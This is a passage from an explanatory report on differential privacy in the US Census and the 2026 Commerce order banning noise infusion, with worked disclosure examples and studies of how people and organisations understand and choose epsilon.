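The Bureau set its privacy budget in June 2021 at ε = 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about homes, with δ = 10^−10. A trial version in April had used 12.2, and the Bureau raised the figure after data users asked for more accuracy. Later tables from the same census used additional budget. The next table shows how the Bureau divided the budget for people in the redistricting data. The last column gives the noise that would have resulted if each level's share had gone to a single set of counts. The Bureau split each share among several sets,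 so the noise in each was larger.

| Level | Share of the budget for people | Lowest possible standard deviation of the noise in a count |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 3.9 |
| State | 35.1% | 1.1 |
| County | 10.9% | 1.9 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.1 |
| Block | 4.0% | 3.1 |

These shares are of ρ, the parameter of the related measure zCDP, which was 2.56 for people in total.

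An ε of 17.14 allows one person's data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 28 million, which on its own is hardly a limit. The guarantee is stronger for narrower questions. If an attacker knows everything about Mary except which block of her block group she lives in, only the block counts can help identify it, and for those ε is about 3.

The unit of privacy is one person's record, but members of a household usually share a block and often a race. When a group's records change together, ρ grows with the square of the group's size. If Mary lives with three relatives, the ε for inferring which block the family lives in rises from about 3 to about 13. The formal guarantee therefore offers little protection for facts the whole household shares.

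### Three sources of error

The noise is random, but the Bureau publishes its settings, so researchers can calculate how large the noise is likely to be. The noise matters most in small places. Two of the Bureau's statisticians, Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata, tested the final settings on the 2010 census. They checked whether the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population was within 5 percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time. This held for block groups with at least about 450 people and towns with at least about 200, but not reliably for smaller ones.

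The adjustment adds a different kind of error, which does not average out. Suppose a county has 1,000 blocks, and its 600 Native American residents all live in 20 of them. In the other 980 blocks, noise with a standard deviation of 3 averages zero, but changing the negative counts to zero would raise the average to 1.2 people per block, adding nearly 1,200 people who do not exist. The county count is only about 600, so the adjustment has to remove people, including some from the 20 blocks where the Native American residents actually live. The published data then make the community look smaller and more scattered than it is.

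To measure this effect, researchers needed the noisy counts from before the adjustment. A Columbia University professor sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act in October 2022, according to the American Redistricting Project, and the Bureau released files of this kind in 2023. Christopher Kenny and colleagues analysed them in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024) and found that the unadjusted counts were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustment introduced some bias but removed much more noise, greatly reducing the error and making the data about as accurate as swapping had.

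Their earlier study, *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), was more critical. It found that trial versions of the system systematically undercounted precincts that were mixed by race or party. Kenny and colleagues warned that districts drawn with such data would probably violate the equal-population rule as courts currently interpret it. Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues, who studied reconstructed data for Texas in the same year, were more reassuring. They found that mapmakers could still balance district populations well enough, and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which is necessary for enforcing the Voting Rights Act.

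Kenny and colleagues also found that they could still accurately predict individuals' race from their names and addresses using the noisy data. These predictions rely on a neighbourhood's racial make-up and on which surnames are common in each racial group, so they work even for people whose records did not affect the tables.

The third source of error is the count itself. The Bureau estimated from its follow-up survey that the 2020 census missed a net 5.0% of Hispanic people, 3.3% of Black people and 5.6% of Native Americans living on reservations, while it overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.6%. In a county with 50,000 Hispanic residents, a 5% undercount leaves out 2,500 people, while the noise may be only a few people. In a block with 50 Hispanic residents, the same undercount is 2.5 people, less than the typical noise. Privacy protection therefore accounts for a tiny part of the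 error in large areas, but it can be the largest part in single blocks.

### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026), which took effect on 4 June 2026, bans noise infusion in all statistical products released by the department's Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis. That leaves the two agencies with coarsening and suppression as ways to protect data. Coarsening, the preferred method, means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. Suppression means leaving figures out, and is allowed only as a last resort, if coarsening would be illegal or would make the product substantially less accurate or useful. The agencies still have a legal duty of confidentiality.

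The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) includes swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) in this category. The Bureau therefore cannot return to swapping, the method it used in 2010, either.

Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Census Bureau still allows probabilistic rounding if its reviewers approve each product, though not for the 2030 census. With rounding to multiples of 5, for example, a count of 1 might become 5 with 20% probability and 0 otherwise. A count of 0 would always stay 0, so a published 5 would prove that the area has at least one person in the category counted, which pure differential privacy would not allow.

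### The case for the ban

The order makes accurate and objective information a primary objective, and the Census Bureau says that noise had raised concerns about whether its statistics were accurate and trustworthy. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told a statisticians' conference in August that the order meant the Bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected". Officials also argued that users can see coarsening and suppression in a table and allow for them, but cannot see noise.

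Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, added that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a policy decision, not a technical one. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a nonprofit, said from the floor that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical, although it determines how much risk to people's privacy is acceptable. Dwork also considers ε a social question. This view supports letting elected governments choose how much protection to require, but it does not show that banning a whole class of methods improves accuracy at a given level of protection.

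The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Second amended complaint* (2025), part of a 2025 lawsuit over the 2020 census, alleged that the census had "counted imaginary people instead of real Americans". Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) quotes a strategy document by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, on republishing "corrected" 2020 results without differential privacy or noncitizens.

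*An American privacy emergency*, a post that Dwork signed with Abowd and five other researchers, quotes an explainer from the Center for Renewing America, which Vought founded. The Center objects that under differential privacy, even with a citizenship question, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". The objection is to confidentiality rather than to inaccuracy. Federal law requires the Bureau to hide individuals' answers whatever method it uses.

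The complaint about accuracy has more substance. A commenter on the post pointed to Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York State, where the 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans. They may be real residents, mistakes on census forms or a product of the noise, and the table alone doesn't show which. Such figures make the data harder to trust, even if the totals for larger areas are very accurate.

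Rounding can distort counts of small groups more than noise does. Suppose each of 1,000 blocks has three Native American residents. Rounding to the nearest ten turns every count into zero, so a researcher who adds up the blocks gets a total of zero. If the Bureau instead added noise with a standard deviation of 3 and made no adjustment, the sum would be within about 190 of the true 3,000 in 95% of cases. The researcher could also calculate that margin of error.

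The objection that noise is invisible seems to apply more strongly to swapping, because the Bureau never published how many households it swapped. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the 2020 system allowed more detailed tables and more open reporting of how privacy protection affected the data.

### The brewery example

Dwork and her co-signers argue that the order will give the public less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Their example builds on one by Nathan Goldschlag about County Business Patterns, the Bureau's local statistics on employers. If a small county has one brewery, the exact number of brewery workers reveals how many people that business employs. If there are two, each owner can subtract their own workers from the total to learn how many the other employs. If the Bureau withholds the figure,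 anyone considering opening a brewery there cannot use it to judge the local market.

In their extended version, the county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Investors can buy shares in only the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. The Bureau can't publish a figure for a single business, so it coarsens the data by publishing only totals for two businesses at a time. The worker counts here are made up for illustration.

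| Published total | Businesses it covers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| A: beer-related, North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
| B: beer-related, South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 29 |
| C: brewing, whole county | Both breweries | 32 |
| D: bottling, whole county | Both bottlers | 14 |
| E: publicly owned, whole county | North Bend brewery and South Bend bottler | 21 |

Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend businesses once. Subtracting B removes the South Bend businesses and leaves 32 + 21 − 29 = 24, which is twice the size of the North Bend brewery, so the brewery has 12 workers. The North Bend bottler then has 17 − 12 = 5 workers, the South Bend brewery 32 − 12 = 20 and the South Bend bottler 21 − 12 = 9. Anyone can do this without inside knowledge of the businesses.

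Totals A to D do not reveal the answer, because they would stay the same if the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler each had one more worker and the other two businesses each had one fewer. Publishing total E as well reveals it, because E groups the businesses in a third way. Someone who checked each table separately could easily miss this.

A careful agency would probably not publish these totals, since statistical offices often require each figure to cover at least three businesses. It could also test all its tables together and withhold total E. The example shows that an agency using coarsening has to check every new table against all the earlier ones and may have to withhold more and more, though it does not prove that coarsening always fails. Under differential privacy, the composition rule already limits the combined leakage from all the tables.

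Rounding would help somewhat. If the Bureau rounded every total to the nearest 5, the same calculation would give the North Bend brewery 10 workers, and anyone who knew the rounding rule could conclude that it has between 7 and 13. Noise also prevents an exact solution, but how well it hides the brewery depends on the unit of privacy. If the unit were one worker, the sensitivity would be 3, because one more worker at the brewery would change A, C and E by 1 each. At ε = 1, the noise in each total would have a scale of 3. An attacker who repeated the calculation would get an estimate of the brewery's size with a standard deviation of about 3.7 workers, and could still be fairly sure that the brewery is small. Hiding the brewery's size would take noise on the scale of its whole workforce.

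Desfontaines argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy for the population census because it kept the data more useful than the other options that stopped the reconstruction attack. If he is right, the Bureau now has to publish less than it did in 2020 or protect people less well.

### Effects on data releases

The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) expects rural areas to lose the most data under DAO 216-26. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be hard to publish. School planners, who need the number of children of each age, might get only five- or ten-year age groups. Officials could apply to see more detailed data in secure research centres, but small communities often lack the money and staff to do so. APDU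 adds that even some critics of the 2020 system are deeply worried about the order.

The Bureau's leaders said in August that they would not discontinue any product because of the order, but Hawes told the conference that it would have unavoidable consequences. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), officials conceded that the ban would prevent the Bureau from publishing some data. These statements are compatible, since a survey can continue with fewer tables or less detail.

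BEA complied within days, publishing its statistics on new foreign investment without noise on 10 June. The first major disruption was to the American Community Survey, the main source of local figures on income, housing, commuting and many other topics. In a notice of 4 August, the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date for the 2025 one-year estimates open while staff looked for methods that complied with the order. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for help resolving the delay. The signatories included groups representing paediatricians, home builders and county governments.

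The Census Bureau released the one-year estimates on 29 October, the date on its press kit, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026). They are a weak test of the order because they cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, with a shorter supplement for areas with at least 20,000, according to a Census Bureau embargo notice (2026). Small towns and neighbourhoods depend on the five-year estimates, which combine five years of answers. On 4 December, the Bureau said it was working towards releasing these in January 2027, as reported in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates* (2026). It promised details and guidance on publication.

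The ban is also taking effect gradually. The Bureau does not expect the survey to comply fully until 2029. The Bureau can keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Its statistics on jobs and commuting rely on unemployment insurance records from the states, and the data-sharing agreements with about a dozen states require noise, so those statistics will continue to include noise until the agreements change. Researchers who work with confidential data may still use noise in papers with a disclaimer that the views are their own.

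### Courts, Congress and the 2030 census

America First Legal, a conservative law firm, filed the Florida lawsuit in September 2025, before the order, to challenge the 2020 data. According to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026), the firm alleged that differential privacy and the Bureau's estimates for dormitories, prisons and similar residences had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. Differential privacy cannot have done so, because the Bureau added no noise to state population totals. The undercount is a more likely cause of any loss, as the follow-up survey estimated that the census had missed 3.5% of Florida's population.

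In December 2025, six months before the Commerce Department banned differential privacy, government lawyers opposed the plaintiffs' request for an immediate judgment. The court dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), so it did not rule on whether differential privacy is lawful. Beecher Local described the dispute as continuing in June. No court seems to have ruled on the 2026 order, although Dwork and her co-signers maintain that the department skipped legally required procedures in issuing it.

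Congress does not appear to have reversed the order either. Before its August break, the House passed a temporary funding bill with no provisions specific to the census, according to The Census Project's *August 2026 Census Project Update* (2026). Some Republicans have introduced bills to add a citizenship question in 2030, and the Bureau included one in its 2026 test.

According to Hardy's *Counted* (2026), the White House budget office is reviewing whether to add a citizenship question, classify noncitizens as nonresidents and collect less detail on race and ethnicity. A citizenship question would make it more important to protect privacy in small areas. If one exact table showed that a block had one noncitizen, and another gave that person's age and sex, a neighbour might be able to identify them. The Census Bureau plans to publish trial data without noise in 2027 and to settle its methods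 for the 2030 census after hearing from the public.

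## Surveys and interviews on how the guarantee is chosen and understood

If choosing ε is a social decision, as both Dwork and some critics of the Census Bureau hold, the public needs to know what differential privacy offers. Surveys suggest that the descriptions people usually read do little to help them understand this.

### What people expect from differential privacy

In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each respondent imagined either that a friend wanted their salary for a pay transparency project or that a doctor wanted to share their medical records with a research charity. In the first survey, 1,216 people chose which of six possible leaks they would want to know more about before deciding whether to share the data. The table compares their answers with the leaks that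 typical systems prevent.

| Who or what might reveal the data | Share who cared | Central model prevents it | Local model prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | 60% | No | Yes |
| The organisation collecting the data | 55% | No | Yes |
| Hackers | 52% | No | Yes |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 44% | No | Yes |
| Published charts | 41% | Yes | Yes |
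| Police with a court order | 40% | No | Yes |

The central model typically prevents only leaks through published charts, and relatively few people worried about those leaks. Respondents who worried about hackers had about three times the odds of agreeing to share when told the risk was zero as when told it was higher than the risk of a bank account breach. The stated risk made no significant difference among those who worried about charts.

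For the second survey, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic work, and condensed them into six short ones. Each of 1,208 people read one description or none, then judged which leaks were possible. Every description made people more likely to rule out at least one leak. Reading that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset" multiplied the odds of ruling out a leak through hacking by about 2.6. Ruling out that leak is correct for the local model but wrong for a typical central system. None of the six descriptions specified which model was in use, and neither did most of the original 76.

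No description of differential privacy significantly increased people's willingness to share their data, though the survey could not rule out a moderate increase. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the descriptions often reassured people about leaks that did not worry them. An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues found that differential privacy made people more willing to share sensitive data, but it excluded anyone who still misunderstood the description after a second reading, and ordinary users rarely have their understanding tested.

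### Explaining ε

None of the six descriptions gave a value of ε. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of explaining ε on 963 people in the United States. Respondents imagined a staff survey in which they wanted to say that their manager did not support them, but feared retaliation. The manager knows that everyone else will answer positively and thinks this employee is equally likely to complain or not. The company adds Laplace noise to the number of complaints before reporting it. Since the true number is 0 or 1, the manager suspects the employee if the reported number is above one half.

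One explanation presented the risk as frequencies. At ε = 0.5, for example, 61 of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe the employee had complained if the employee had in fact done so, compared with 39 if the employee had not. The first number is 100 × (1 − e^(−ε/2)/2). The last column of the table, which respondents did not see, gives the highest certainty the manager could reach.

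| ε | Reports that suggest a complaint, if the employee complained | Reports that suggest a complaint, if not | Manager's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 in 100 | 48 in 100 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 61 in 100 | 39 in 100 | 62% |
| 2 | 82 in 100 | 18 in 100 | 88% |
| 4 | 93 in 100 | 7 in 100 | 98% |

Other respondents saw the same frequencies with rows of icons, or five sample reports for each choice. Nanayakkara and colleagues then asked two true-or-false questions about how much the employee's answer would affect the manager's belief. Compared with sample reports, the odds of a better score were 4.7 times as high with frequencies in text and 7.6 times as high with icons. Compared with a standard description without ε, both frequency formats also made people more likely to feel they had enough information to decide, but they did not make people more confident that they understood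 the protection.

People became less willing to answer honestly or take part as ε rose. The fitted model implies that the odds of their doing so at ε = 4 were less than half those at ε = 0.1. But the sample reports, which people understood least, persuaded the most people to share. Consent rates are therefore a poor measure of how good an explanation is. *Models Matter* (2024), a survey on explaining the central and local models, also cautions against judging explanations by consent rates.

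The staff survey happened only once. If the company repeated it every month at ε = 0.5 with fresh noise, and the employee complained each time, a manager who combined twelve reports would suspect the employee about 79% of the time instead of 61%. An explanation that covered only one report would understate the risk.

Some respondents cared about accuracy as well as privacy because they wanted their complaint to have an effect. *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022) describes a study that addressed this by showing people maps of location data with low, moderate and high noise before they chose a level.

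### How organisations chose ε

The people who set ε have found it difficult too. For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed 11 people at seven organisations between July and October 2016. These were all the organisations the researchers then knew to be using differential privacy. Three were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research.

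The interviewees had no agreed method for choosing ε. Some ran simulations to find a value that made the results accurate enough for their product. Others calculated which value would match the accuracy of an earlier system. Only one team put privacy ahead of accuracy. It estimated how easily an attacker could identify someone from repeated reports, chose ε to prevent this, and found that the results were still more accurate than it needed. Another interviewee had a total budget of ε = 0.1 and called it "an arbitrary choice".

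The organisations also chose different units of privacy. An interviewee who worked on browser data protected each domain name, because the organisation needed to know about sites, not individual users. Another chose a user-level guarantee, although it was harder to achieve, because it better matched what people want protected. Privacy budgets ranged from 0.1 in total to between 1 and 4 over a year, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing the unit of privacy.

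Three interviewees from different organisations struggled to explain privacy budgets to their colleagues. Non-technical staff found it hard to accept that they could query the data no further once the budget had run out. Theorems rarely convinced colleagues that differential privacy was worth using, but simulations with sliders did, because they showed the noisy results approaching the true figures in large samples. These simulations show how accurate the results are, but not what an attacker could learn from them.

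These interviews are now ten years old. In 2019, Dwork and colleagues wrote that organisations that had adopted differential privacy more recently were struggling with the same questions.

### Analysing data without seeing it

Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look at the Data!*, watched 19 people use DP Creator, a prototype for publishing and querying statistics with differential privacy. The participants, nine social scientists and ten managers of research data archives, had experience with sensitive data but no training in differential privacy. Nine of the 19 acted as data publishers, and ten acted as analysts who could not see the raw data. Some of the study's researchers had helped design the tool.

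Participants understood that giving one statistic more of the privacy budget made it more accurate and left less for the others. They had more trouble entering a range for each variable, which the tool uses to set the noise. Taking the range from the data, for example ages 5 to 96, could reveal the age of the youngest or oldest person, so users have to rely on general knowledge and enter something like 0 to 110.

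One participant entered a wide range for income, believing that this would hide a sensitive variable better. The wide range made the result noisier without strengthening the guarantee. Another analyst had worked with similar data for a month but did not know whether a key variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The analyst set the upper limit too high and got a histogram that was impossible to interpret. In real use, correcting this mistake would have used more of the privacy budget.

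The error estimates also caused confusion. The tool showed one analyst that each bar of a histogram could be off by about 300 people, but not how many people were in the dataset. An error of 300 matters a lot in a dataset of 1,000 people but hardly at all in one of 10 million. Sarathy and colleagues suggest using part of the privacy budget at the start to publish basic facts such as the number of records.

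Analysts normally look at data in many ways before they know what to ask, but each look uses up part of a privacy budget. Participants therefore doubted that the tool would suit exploratory research. They also thought that the noise and the hidden steps in preparing the data would make it hard to replicate earlier studies. They were more optimistic about giving the public simple statistics from data that are currently closed, and several found the results less noisy than they had expected.

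Some participants feared that a wrong setting would expose people's data and damage their own careers. One said they would accept the default ε. The prototype's designers had set this default to 1 for data that could cause material harm if disclosed, though Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how to choose ε. Software designers may therefore end up choosing ε for many of their users.

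The study did not test whether people could choose a suitable unit of privacy, because every dataset had one row per person. If each row had been a purchase or a clinic visit, the same settings would have protected only a single purchase or visit, rather than all of a person's rows.

### Guidelines and public registers

NIST's guidelines, which Near and colleagues completed in March 2025, cover the value of ε and other choices that affect the guarantee, such as the unit of privacy and who adds the noise, according to *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025).

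In a presentation on the 2023 draft, NIST warned that noise affects small groups more and that differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data if someone hacks the server. Half the respondents in the survey by Cummings and colleagues worried about hacking, so a public description of a central system should include the second warning.

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan had already proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in 2019. For each dataset, an organisation would have to disclose the following:

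| Item | What the organisation would disclose |
|---|---|
| Paths of privacy loss | How using the data could expose one person's information to others or affect what others see |
| Unit of privacy | What one change to the data covers, such as one film or a whole viewing history |
| ε | Its value for each unit and each path |
| Burn rate | How much privacy loss builds up per user over time |
| Retirement | The total loss at which the organisation stops using the data |
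| Variant | Whether the guarantee is pure, allows a slack δ or takes another form |
| Reasons | How the organisation made these choices and tested its assumptions |

The burn rate and the retirement threshold would show how privacy loss accumulates over repeated releases. For example, a company that published only a daily ε of 4 for emoji reports would also have to disclose how much the loss could grow over a month, or that it had set no limit.

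Dwork and colleagues doubted that companies would disclose all this voluntarily and argued for a law requiring it. The current register relies on voluntary contributions instead. OpenDP, the open-source project that also developed DP Creator, announced it in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) as a place where practitioners could share details of their systems and learn from others' choices. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed that NIST host it. A voluntary register can help careful organisations, but those with the weakest guarantees have the least reason to contribute.

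Experts also want clearer information for users. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study on designing a privacy label, agreed that the label should include ε, δ and other measures of privacy loss, such as the ρ used for the census.

None of the seven items in the 2019 proposal specifically covers how strongly different people's records depend on one another. An organisation could describe this under paths of privacy loss or its reasons, but it could also complete every item without mentioning families or friends. Some practitioners did raise correlations in interviews. One worried that people who visit one website tend to visit related ones, and another that metadata could link different types of data. Both examples involve several records of the same person. A user-level guarantee would cover those records, but not the records of relatives.

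### What people might say about relatives and friends

Neither Cummings and colleagues nor Nanayakkara and colleagues asked people about inferences from their friends' or relatives' data. In the first survey by Cummings and colleagues, fewer than 2% of respondents added a leak that was not on the survey's list. The low figure does not show that people are unconcerned about such inferences, because the questions were about sharing their own salary or medical records.

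The second survey also treated as false the claim that published charts could reveal a respondent's salary. But if a bank pays all its cashiers the same, a chart of their average pay reveals what each one earns, including any who refused to take part.

An explanation of differential privacy can make a privacy risk look more or less serious depending on the comparison it uses. Nanayakkara and colleagues compared what happens if a person takes part with what happens if they do not, because people can rarely stop a whole data collection. This comparison matches the causal reading of differential privacy. An earlier study by Franzen and colleagues, which Nanayakkara and colleagues discuss, instead compared taking part with nobody's data being collected.

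In the example of Mary and her nine infected relatives, the health office adds noise at ε = 0.5. If Mary takes part, about 96 out of 100 possible counts would lead an attacker to conclude that she is infected. If she stays out and the attacker knows this, about 95 still would. Without a published count, the attacker would have to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. An accurate explanation could make the risk seem negligible by comparing 96 with 95, or serious by comparing 96 with 50.

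A survey could show people both comparisons and ask which matters more to them, and whether they would accept less accurate health statistics in return for protecting each household as a unit. The answers would help an organisation decide what to promise, but they would not reveal which people's records are related or how strongly. They also would not reduce the noise needed to protect a whole household.

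Surveys are even less useful for deciding whose wishes should count. If Alice wants to hide her friendship with Charlie and he wants to make it public, knowing what most people prefer does not resolve their disagreement.
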